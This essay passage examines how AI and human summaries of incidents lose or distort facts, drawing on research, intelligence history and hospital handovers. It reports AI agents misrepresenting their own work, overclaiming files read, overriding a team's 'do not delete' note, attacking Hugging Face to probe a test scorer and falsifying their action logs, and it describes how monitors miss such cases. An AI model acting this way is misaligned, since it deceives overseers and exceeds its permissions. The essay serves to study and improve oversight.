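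West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work. That is understandable, but the staff member who used Copilot did so without authorization, and a ban will not help much if senior officers still don't ask where a claim came from.

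## AI summaries of incidents inside AI companies

The police in Birmingham and the analyst in Hawaii used AI to write about events in the outside world. Inside an AI company, the event may be something an AI agent did. The agent often writes the first account itself, and a second model may decide whether any person hears about it, so people may not be involved until the third relay.

### From a long log to a short brief

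*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested how well models summarize computer failures from logs that averaged 56,000 lines. Software usually reduces a log that long to a page by splitting it into segments, having a model summarize them, and combining the summaries. Other programs group similar cases and flag the serious ones. Each of these steps can lose an important fact.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that investigates security incidents taken from training courses for analysts. When a search returns more text than a set limit, such as 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software splits the text into segments. A model summarizes the first segment, then updates that summary with each later segment in turn. The investigating agent works from the final summary.

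The model has to decide what to keep from the first segment before it has read the others. A log entry about a routine password change looks trivial until someone uses that password 40,000 lines later, and by then the summary may no longer mention it. Suppose each rewriting keeps a minor detail with probability r. If there are K segments, a detail in segment j goes through K − j + 1 rewritings:

P(kept) = r^(K − j + 1)

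Suppose a model reads a log in five segments, rewriting its summary after each one, and each rewriting has a 90% chance of keeping any given detail. A detail from the last segment then has a 90% chance of reaching the final summary, but one from the first segment has only a 59% chance. The cause of an incident tends to appear early in the log, so it is more likely to be lost than later details. The software could instead summarize each segment separately and merge the results. Each detail would then go through two rewritings and have an 81% chance of surviving, but the model would summarize the fifth segment without information from the first, such as a password change that explains later events.

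The question given to a summarizer also affects which facts it keeps. Jajodia and colleagues' summarizer receives the question the agent is trying to answer, which helps it ignore clutter but also leads it to drop facts that bear on questions nobody has asked. The researchers rewrote many of the original course questions because the wording presupposed the answer. For example, they changed "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" to ask whether there was any evidence of a port scan, which is a search for ways into a computer.

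The best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the failures came from poor investigation, so this result is weak evidence of how much information today's summarizers lose.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for bad behavior. Models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and score each problem from 0 to 7 for severity. They then group similar problems and summarize each group. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules, so the filter is useful, but it will tend to miss cases where ChatGPT misled users without upsetting them.

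*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on using language models to analyze logs, points out that the events most useful for a diagnosis are often rare and buried among routine messages. A summary of a group describes its typical member, so it leaves those events out.

A severity label can also measure the wrong thing. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet. The request could have meant certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows without warning the user, who reported losing all the data. OpenAI classed this as a minor violation of its rules. That may be the right reading of the rules, but a manager who sorted cases by that label would find this one near the bottom.

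OpenAI uses a *monitor* on the coding agents its staff use. The monitor is an AI system that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones for people to review. In March 2026 the company said that it covered 99.9% of this internal traffic. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read everything an agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Under this arrangement, no person routinely checks the cases that the monitor rates as less serious.

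In Iakovlev and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 0.73 out of 1, just below the 0.75 that marked a good match with the reference summary. It and the other leading models were nearly perfect at identifying what had gone wrong, but did less well at reconstructing the timeline and backing their claims with log entries. In its worst-supported summaries, GPT-5.4 had mostly omitted or misread the critical evidence. An engineer who receives such a summary will often get the right cause without the evidence needed to check it, which is another example of uncertainty absorption. However, the logs were synthetic, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

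### Agents' accounts of their own work

These tests gave the summarizer an accurate log. In practice, a busy engineer often reads only the agent's final report on its own work, which tends to be too favorable.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the record of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, a user complained that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code threw away every instruction it was supposed to carry out.

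One wrong claim in a long report was enough to count, so the 37% is not the share of facts that agents get wrong. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success.

Agents also exaggerate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report how they had done it. All the files fitted within what each model could read at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 reviews. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention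 the gap.

Models differed in whether their reports misled by false claims or by omission. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it falsely claimed a complete review 59% of the time and disclosed the unread files the rest of the time. Grok-4.6 made the false claim only 10% of the time, but it didn't mention the unread files 66% of the time. Checking each sentence for truth would catch most of Opus 5's misleading reports but few of Grok-4.6's.

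Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Someone who has been told that the review was complete has no reason to have the unread files checked.

An agent's admission of failure is more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents, and compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits Crawford and Sobel's model. An agent that tends to exaggerate its success is believable when it reports a failure, like the commander who calls an incident minor.

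### One invented incident in four texts

In this invented incident, an engineer asks an agent on a Friday evening to free space on a shared server. The agent deletes 212 folders, including three that belong to another team. That team had left a note asking people not to delete them, which the agent read but judged to be probably out of date. The agent then checks 40 of the 212 folders, finds signs that the other team was still using its three, and restores two of them from a backup. The third had no backup, and its file names show that it held the results of safety tests on a model due for release on Monday.

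| Text | Wording | What the writer dropped or hardened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "Cleanup complete. I removed 210 unused folders and verified that nothing in use was affected." | Dropped the note and the lost folder, and turned a check of 40 folders into a check of them all |
| The monitor's alert | "Severity 4 of 7. Agent read a note asking users not to delete three folders, judged it out of date and deleted them. Two restored. Third may be unrecoverable." | Dropped the file names |
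| The on-call engineer's summary | "Cleanup agent deleted another team's folders by mistake. Restored from backup." | Dropped the note and the third folder, and turned a deliberate choice into a slip |
| The leadership brief, which a model wrote from the weekend's on-call summaries | "One minor agent error, fully resolved." | Dropped what the agent did, and turned "restored" into "fully resolved" |

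The head of the company has to decide whether to release the new model on Monday and whether agents may keep deleting files without a person's approval. The head, who has read only the brief, allows both, but someone who had read the transcript would postpone the release until the team had repeated its tests and would suspend the agents' permission to delete.

The information needed for the two decisions was lost at different points. The monitor's alert recorded that the agent had read a request and overridden it, which was a good reason to suspend the permission. The on-call engineer, who had eleven other alerts to deal with, removed that reason by writing "by mistake". But the monitor had already left out the file names, so even an exact copy of its alert would not have shown anyone that the release should be postponed. The model that wrote the brief did little wrong by comparison, since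 it had only the engineer's two sentences and "fully resolved" is a natural way to shorten them.

The wording could as easily have exaggerated the incident. If the engineer had written "agent defied instructions and destroyed data", the brief might have mentioned a rogue agent, and the head of the company might have shut down every agent even though the problem was a badly labeled folder.

### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

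In July 2026, many of the agents OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to find out what the agents had done and why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually frank about how hard that was.

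The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for them to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check the analysis but found both it and the evidence hard to follow, and they had to trust the Sol agents to a substantial extent.

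The investigators also had to check whether they had the right transcripts. On the first two visits they worked with about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how typical the attackers were. On the third visit OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To test for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

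In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They had used AI to search for these cases, and they admitted that the search had missed some and that skillful tampering might leave no trace. They thought large-scale tampering unlikely because they would have expected to find some moderately ambitious attempts too, and they found none. That argument is sensible, but it depends on the same AI search having been able to detect those attempts.

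METR lists several mistakes by the analyzing agents. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The human investigators made mistakes too. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

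The investigators were more worried about slant, because they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyzing agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that this account might have made the behavior sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

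The investigators also considered whether the analyzing agents had deliberately deceived them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents, so it was in effect reporting on copies of itself. They wrote that they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied". They had noticed no specific case of lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

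They could not rule out that the model misled them, but they did not find that it had. The evidence for ordinary unreliability is much stronger. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left files unread in 59 of 100 reviews and disclosed this in only three of those. An investigator who asks such a model whether it has read every transcript should not put much weight on a yes.

The investigators had interests of their own, but they disclosed more about the pressures on them than most people who relay an incident report do. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and asked for one of the seven questions the two sides agreed on. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted any important removals. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also wrote that a harsh report might discourage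 other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

### How the first public accounts compare

Journalists and companies had been describing the attack for six weeks before METR published its report on August 26.

| Subject | Earlier public account | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | "An autonomous AI agent system" (Hugging Face, July 16) | About 700 agents, out of some 1,200 that used the message board |
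| Why | To find answers to the test (Fortune, July 29) | Mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked |
| Whether the agents knew it was wrong | They may not have considered it cheating (Fortune, July 29) | Many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task |
| When OpenAI found out | Unknown (Fortune, July 29) | An alert on July 19 and firm evidence on July 20 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is still largely accurate. The company could see what was happening on its own servers but not who was behind it, and the word it used, "system", can describe 700 agents. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) used a similar term, "AI agent framework", although its headline referred to a single agent. By July 29, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) was describing what "the agent"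 had done and quoting a Hugging Face employee who thought it had behaved fairly cautiously. When the real number came out, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted it with the "one or two agents" of earlier reports.

The number of agents involved affects what a company should do next. If one agent went looking for test answers, the obvious remedy is to protect the answers. But if hundreds of agents organized themselves over several days without anyone noticing, the company has to look at how its agents communicate and who is monitoring them.

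Some corrections went too far in the other direction. Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stated as fact that the agents weren't attacking the site to uncover the exam's answers. METR had written only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer. It based this on AI agents' analysis of 100 transcripts from the hour when most attackers joined. METR's analyzing agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, but also an interest in task solutions or other agents' records in 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive in around 60% and solutions or records in roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

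The Washington Examiner also reported that the 700 agents attacked over six days. The message board was active for six days within the period METR studied, from July 8 to July 13, but METR dates the start of the attack to July 11.

The companies also revised their own accounts. Hugging Face amended its post to make clear that the breach was of a program one customer was running on the cloud company Modal, not of Modal itself. Forlini wrote that it had done so "quietly". The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not a failure as long as the company dates and explains them. Early accounts do have to change, but a reader who can't see what changed may go on repeating the old version.

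The most serious gap was inside OpenAI. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already had evidence on its computers that its own agents were responsible. Forlini reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody had yet written a summary that could have distorted those signals.

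### What AI summaries do well

That failure is also an argument for using more AI, because only a machine can read everything that thousands of agents do. Suppose 5 of 100,000 transcripts record a serious incident. If people read a random 1% of them, they have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the five (1 − 0.99⁵). A monitor that reads them all and recognizes each incident only 60% of the time has a 99% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.4⁵). This assumes that its misses are independent, which is optimistic, because if all five incidents are of a kind it can't recognize, it will miss them all.

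A model can also reduce the number of relays between the transcript and the brief. In the earlier example, where each relay reverses a yes-or-no fact 10% of the time, about 30% of reports are wrong after four relays. A single model that wrote the brief directly from the transcript would do better even if it were wrong 25% of the time. In the invented incident, the company's model couldn't do this because it was placed at the end of the chain and didn't read the transcript. It could only improve the wording of what the engineer passed on.

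AI makes summarizing incidents much faster. GPT-5.4 took between seven and ten minutes on average to summarize one of Iakovlev and colleagues' incidents, and each summary cost about $2. Their main results compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether an engineer would have done better, but few people could get through 56,000 lines in ten minutes. METR's investigators judged that an inquiry like theirs would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. They also thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Both judgments are plausible, but a company in the middle of an incident doesn't have that much time.

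Models can also catch errors in other models' reports. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report, the record of the agent's work, and a guide to the usual kinds of false claim. It scored 93% at telling faithful reports from unfaithful ones, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. When they just asked it whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 percentage points lower. Sheahan found that more capable models were better at judging how serious a problem was, so these results will probably improve.

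A model may refuse to analyze an incident. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models, safety guardrails led the models to refuse much of the work, and the company switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. METR's investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI turned off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's filters. A company should find out whether a model will do this work before it has an incident to investigate.

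### What the law requires in a first report

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents, and the deadlines fall while the facts are still coming in.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model |
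| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short and plain description |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" under the act. Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the company's response |

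The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. A company that signs it promises updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Facts about an incident emerge over time, so a series of reports works better than a single short statement, provided that officials read the later reports as carefully as the first.

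Someone also has to decide whether an incident qualifies, and will often do so from a summary. Most of California's categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The folder incident would almost certainly fall short of that. Still, a lawyer would need to know what the agent had read and how it had reasoned before deciding, and would not look into either after reading "by mistake" in the summary.

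The Hugging Face attack shows how little a company may know by these deadlines, whether or not the attack met any of the legal definitions. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible. Counting from that date, a report would have been due on July 23 under a 72-hour rule, July 25 under a five-day rule and August 4 under a 15-day rule. METR's investigators received the fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit, on August 15 and 16.

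## Ways to keep a summary faithful and to check it

A company with 72 hours to report an incident, or a minister with ten minutes to respond to one, will usually have to act on a summary. Hospitals, intelligence agencies and AI researchers have tried several ways to make these summaries safer to rely on. Researchers have tested two of these methods on AI summaries: writing a second summary, and checking the first against its source. The evidence for the other methods comes mostly from people, or from AI agents that send each other reports.

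### A fixed order for handing over

A doctor finishing a shift has a few minutes to tell the next doctor about each patient, which is much like the duty officer's job. I-PASS, named after the initials of its five parts, is a fixed order for these handovers. The table applies it to the invented border incident.

| Part | What the duty officer and headquarters would say |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "Possibly serious. There is a glow near a fuel depot." |
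| Patient summary | "One guard, three kilometers away, heard two bangs at 2:10. The cause is unclear. A tanker was unloading earlier." |
| Action list | "We'll keep phoning the depot and send a patrol." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If the patrol finds drone wreckage, wake the minister." |
| Synthesis by receiver | Headquarters repeats it: "So you don't know the cause yet, and a patrol is on its way." |

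The last part sends information back down the chain. If headquarters had answered "So the enemy has hit the depot", the duty officer could have corrected the mistake immediately.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested the I-PASS handover program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They recorded errors for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and then recorded errors for the same six months of the following year. Junior doctors took a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100. Preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

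The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so something else may have caused part of the fall in errors. The nurses who looked for errors also knew whether the program had started, though the doctors who classified the errors did not. In the study's favor, unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Written and spoken handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Leaving out the hospital with the largest fall reduces the overall drop from 23% to about 17%. Medication errors, which made up nearly half the total, barely changed.

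Starmer and colleagues introduced the five-part format, training and supervision together, so nobody can tell how much the format itself contributed. Later evidence that patients benefit is weaker. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine parts of the handover were still better after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions or the complications they compared. Staff also follow the format less closely over time. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the program's most evident limitation, and cites an electronic form that raised compliance from 73% to 96%.

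A language model can fill in the same form every time, so compliance should be less of a problem. The readback is harder to copy, because it relies on the guard who made the report to correct mistakes when headquarters repeats it. When the source is a transcript, a person or another model has to compare the summary with it.

### Separating evidence from judgment

In 1964, the Marines at Phu Bai sent out their own inference as a North Vietnamese plan. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), would have required them to label the inference as their own. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. In the border case, the two bangs are information, the idea that this week's drones were looking for fuel depots is an assumption, and "suspected drone attack" is a judgment. Under the directive, analysts should also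 explain how a wrong assumption would affect a judgment, and name findings that would change the judgment.

The directive also gives seven phrases fixed meanings.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Like Kent's table, this scale would reveal a large disagreement between two analysts, but its bands are wide. In the earlier example, the minister would evacuate the depot if the chance of an attack were above 40%. The chance was 29% given a report from one listening post, and 44% given reports from three independent posts. Both figures fall in the "unlikely" band, so a minister who saw only that word couldn't tell whether to evacuate.

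Readers also tend to ignore such scales unless the numbers are in front of them. In a 2019 online experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people statements that used the directive's phrases. People's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw the words alone, and 66% of the time when the range followed each phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the table behind a link or in a pop-up note did not help much. Someone relaying a summary who cuts the brackets to save space removes most of the benefit.

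Analysts may also state their confidence, which is supposed to describe how good the evidence is, not how likely the event is. A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to 2019, concludes that efforts to put this into practice have largely failed. Agencies used different criteria, and most reports seemed to state "moderate" confidence by default. Senior readers complained about sentences that combined confidence with likelihood. ODNI banned such sentences, but the confusion continued.

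The scales for likelihood and confidence are hard to keep apart. The paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this is low. An analyst with such poor evidence should not be almost certain. The summary would probably be clearer if it dropped the confidence level and described the evidence, for instance "one guard, at night, three kilometers away".

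Rules also have drawbacks. The Cipher Brief warns that following them can become a "performative" exercise. The people who enforce them may also have interests of their own. In February 2026, the CIA's director ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports. *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026) says that a review of the past decade's work had found that they fell short on analysis and political independence. A former senior reviewer of the President's Daily Brief read the three that the CIA published and disagreed. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, the reviewer argues that they properly separated evidence from policy, and that retracting them could teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. Outsiders can't tell who is right from three of the 19 reports. Retracting a report years later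 also can't help anyone who has already acted on it.

### Going back to the source

A summary can't include everything, but it can make the missing facts easier to find. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, illustrate this with a service center that has 12 appointments but can handle only 11 itself. An outside provider could take the twelfth. Each appointment has its own record of any outside provider who could do it. An AI agent reads each record and sends a yes or no to a coordinator, in answer to one of two questions:

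- Is one particular provider available for this appointment?
- Is any provider available for it?

The two reports are equally short and accurate. If the answer to the first question is yes, the coordinator has a name and the schedule is complete, whereas with a yes to the second, the coordinator gets no name but learns which record to open.

Suppose each appointment has a 20% chance of having an outside provider, who is equally likely to be any of ten people. The researchers' formulas then give these results.

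| What the agents report | Chance of an answer without opening a record | Records opened on average | Most records opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one particular provider is available | 22% | 3.9 | 12 |
| Whether any provider is available | 7% | 0.9 | 1 |

The first kind of report more often settles the matter immediately, but on average it leaves the coordinator with about four times as much to read. Busy leaders tend to want the first kind, but the second may serve them better when the answer is uncertain. An example of the second is "The cause is unclear. The depot's unloading log would show whether the tanker was still there."

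Ao and colleagues also say to stop checking once the same decision would be right in every situation the reports leave open. Fire engines should go to the depot whether a drone or a tanker caused the fire, so the minister can send them at once. Retaliation can only be right if there was an attack, so it has to wait until someone finds out whether there was one.

Their theory also explains why rereading a summary often doesn't help. They divide the chance of a wrong decision into two parts:

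chance of error = V + e

V is the error that would remain even if the reader made the best possible use of the reports. The rest of the error, e, comes from using them badly. A reviewer who looks at the same reports can reduce e, but reducing V requires new information.

In a small test, an AI planner solved five of eight scheduling problems correctly from reports alone. A second AI reviewed its plans using the same reports and also got five right. A reviewer that could open the original records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Three extra correct answers could be luck, but the researchers calculated that the first planner had already made the best decision the reports allowed in every case, so more thought about the reports could not have helped. The records in the test were accurate, which people investigating an incident can't count on.

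Another approach is to send some of the source along with the report. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents working on parts of a task can pause and message the agent in charge. Each message contains the agent's status, a request, and evidence (the key results that support the request). The researchers removed each part in turn and measured success on tasks whose circumstances changed while the agents worked. Success fell with every removal, and it fell most without the evidence, because the agent in charge could no longer judge whether to believe the report. They ran each version only twice, so the ranking is tentative.

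In one of their examples, an agent had to find the 2020 estimate of Greenland's population, to the nearest thousand, as Wikipedia gave it at the start of 2021. It kept finding later figures, such as 56,699 for 2024, so it reported this and asked for access to old versions of the page. The agent in charge gave it a suitable tool, and it found 56,081, which made the correct answer 56,000. The 2024 figure would have rounded to 57,000. If the agent in charge had received only "population found: 57,000", it would have had no reason to object.

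The messages made up about 9% of the computing cost on the changing tasks, but the whole system still cost less to run than two competing systems because its agents wasted less work. The agent in charge was a language model, which can read tool outputs faster than a minister can, so a version for human readers would need much shorter extracts.

### When the raw report misleads

Reading the original reports is not always safer than reading a summary. Curveball's story reached the American government as almost 100 raw reports, and a leader who had read them all would have found one man's fabrications in convincing detail.

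Before the Iraq war, some officials bypassed the intelligence analysts. In 2002, a small team under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, searched raw reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda and briefed senior officials at the Pentagon, the CIA and the White House on the results. The team listed an alleged meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, the lead September 11 hijacker, as a known contact. The claim came from a single source, and the CIA doubted it. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that the evidence did not support it. In 2007, the Pentagon's Inspector General found the team's work legal and authorized but inappropriate, partly because the team had not made clear how far it departed from the intelligence agencies' shared view. Feith replied that his staff had been criticizing the CIA's work, as officials should. He had a point, since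 the agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, but his team had replaced the analysts' selection of the evidence with its own.

Leaders can also use raw reports to persuade others. According to Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026), the White House declassified selected raw reports in July 2026 to back claims of election interference that the agencies' finished analysis did not support. Curlee, who worked on the National Security Council staff under President Biden and President Trump, is a strong critic of the current administration. But anyone who can choose a few reports from thousands can support almost any story without altering any of them.

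A reader of raw reports therefore needs answers to several questions:

- Did the source see the event or hear about it from someone else?
- What does the source have to gain, and how often has it been right before?
- Who has translated or edited the report?
- Which other reports contradict it?
- Who chose this report, and from how many?

People often forget the last question, though METR's investigators did check how complete their set of transcripts was. A leader with less time can ask a specialist who has seen the rest of the reports. The raw report is then most useful attached to the summary, so readers can check doubtful points against it.

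### Second routes and second summaries

An analyst whose boss is softening a report needs a way to raise the problem with someone else. American intelligence analysts can go to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, an independent official who keeps complaints confidential in most cases and can open inquiries into biased reporting. Analysts outside ODNI must first try their own agency's procedures, unless they think those won't protect their confidentiality. This process might suit a months-long dispute like the one at Central Command, but it is far too slow for an urgent decision at 3 a.m.

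For urgent cases, an organization could let anyone whose report is in the summary call the decision-maker's office to correct it. With such a line, the video analysts in Uruzgan could have told the captain directly that the convoy was driving away. But too many calls could delay the important ones. In August 1964, people sent so many Flash messages that Captain Herrick's doubts were held up in the queue. A direct line is therefore useful only if people save it for errors that could change the decision.

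A second summary can be produced without waiting for anyone to complain, and researchers have tried this with AI. When Lee and colleagues merged summaries by two models, the verdict changed on 25.6% of company filings. This was better than using a single plain summary, but checking two summaries against the source and choosing one worked better still and cost slightly less.

The benefit depends on the two summarizers making different mistakes. Suppose each has probability p of leaving out a vital caveat, and ρ is the correlation between their omissions:

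chance that both omit it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two summaries each have a 30% chance of omitting a caveat and the omissions are independent, both will lack it 9% of the time. If the correlation between omissions is 0.8, both will lack it 26% of the time, hardly better than a single summary. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so two copies of one model may give false reassurance. Both summarizers also have to start from the raw report, since summarizing the first summary can't restore what it left out.

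When two summaries disagree, the reader should see the disagreement. Pan and colleagues recommend preserving dissent between agents for a similar reason, though they did not test this on summaries. In 1964, the analysts at San Miguel independently read the same intercept as the Marines did. Their reading would have been much more useful if someone had sent it up side by side with the Marines' reading.

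### Planting a known incident

An organization can test its reporting chain by submitting an invented incident at the bottom and seeing what reaches the top. Airports run a similar test by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The airport test shows whether the screener noticed the weapon, but not what the airport's director would hear about it.

To test the whole chain, someone has to write down beforehand which decision the full record supports and which facts that decision depends on. The tester then looks for those facts in each relay's version. In the invented case of the deleted folders, the vital facts were the note and the file names. The tester would find that they disappeared at different steps, which means the company had two separate faults to fix. Comparing only the final brief with the transcript would show that both facts were missing, but not which relay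 dropped each one.

A handful of tests is weak evidence that a reporting chain preserves vital facts. If the chance of losing a vital fact is f, the chance that n planted incidents all arrive intact is (1 − f)ⁿ. Even if 20 out of 20 arrive intact, the chain could be losing a vital fact in as many as 14% of cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Running that many tests would be a heavy burden on human staff, but a company could run them on its AI summarizers overnight.

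Testing AI summaries by planting faults is still mainly a proposal. Pan and colleagues name "compressed handoffs" as a way for groups of AI agents to fail, and list deliberate errors among the methods for testing AI systems. Feng and colleagues planted faults by removing agents' tools at random while the agents worked. Agents that could immediately report the problem recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. But the study tested whether agents reported trouble to another AI. There seems to be no published test that follows a planted incident from an agent's transcript to a leadership brief.

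Planted incidents can also be dangerous. On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command. Screens at several command posts showed a massive attack, and fighters took off. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Anyone who plants an incident needs someone senior who knows about it and can stop the response, even though that person can't then take part in the test.

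### The leadership brief, rewritten

The head of the AI company read "One minor agent error, fully resolved" and had two decisions to make. A better brief would start from those decisions and be based on the transcript rather than the engineer's two sentences.

| Heading | Text of the brief |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Whether to release the new model on Monday, and whether agents may keep deleting files without a person's approval. |
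| Known | On Friday evening, a cleanup agent deleted 212 folders from a shared server. Three belonged to another team, which had left a note asking people not to delete them. The agent read the note and judged it probably out of date. It later restored two of the three. The third had no backup. |
| Inferred | The lost folder almost certainly (95–99%) held results of safety tests on the new model, judging by its file names. The other team was very likely (80–95%) still using all three. |
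| Independent sources | One, the agent's transcript. The monitor's alert and the engineer's summary both derive from it. Nobody has yet checked the server's own log or asked the other team. |
| Missing | Whether the team has another copy of the test results. Whether anyone was using the 172 deleted folders that the agent never checked. |
| What would change the decision | A complete copy of the results would remove this reason to postpone the release. If the team confirms that its note was out of date, the case for suspending agents' permission to delete is weaker. |

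Every earlier version omitted the 172 unchecked folders, though nobody had hidden them. The agent had claimed to have checked everything, and the later relays covered the three folders that had already caused trouble. The "Missing" heading prompts the writer to look for such gaps. The "Independent sources" heading also shows that one phone call to the other team could settle most of what is uncertain.

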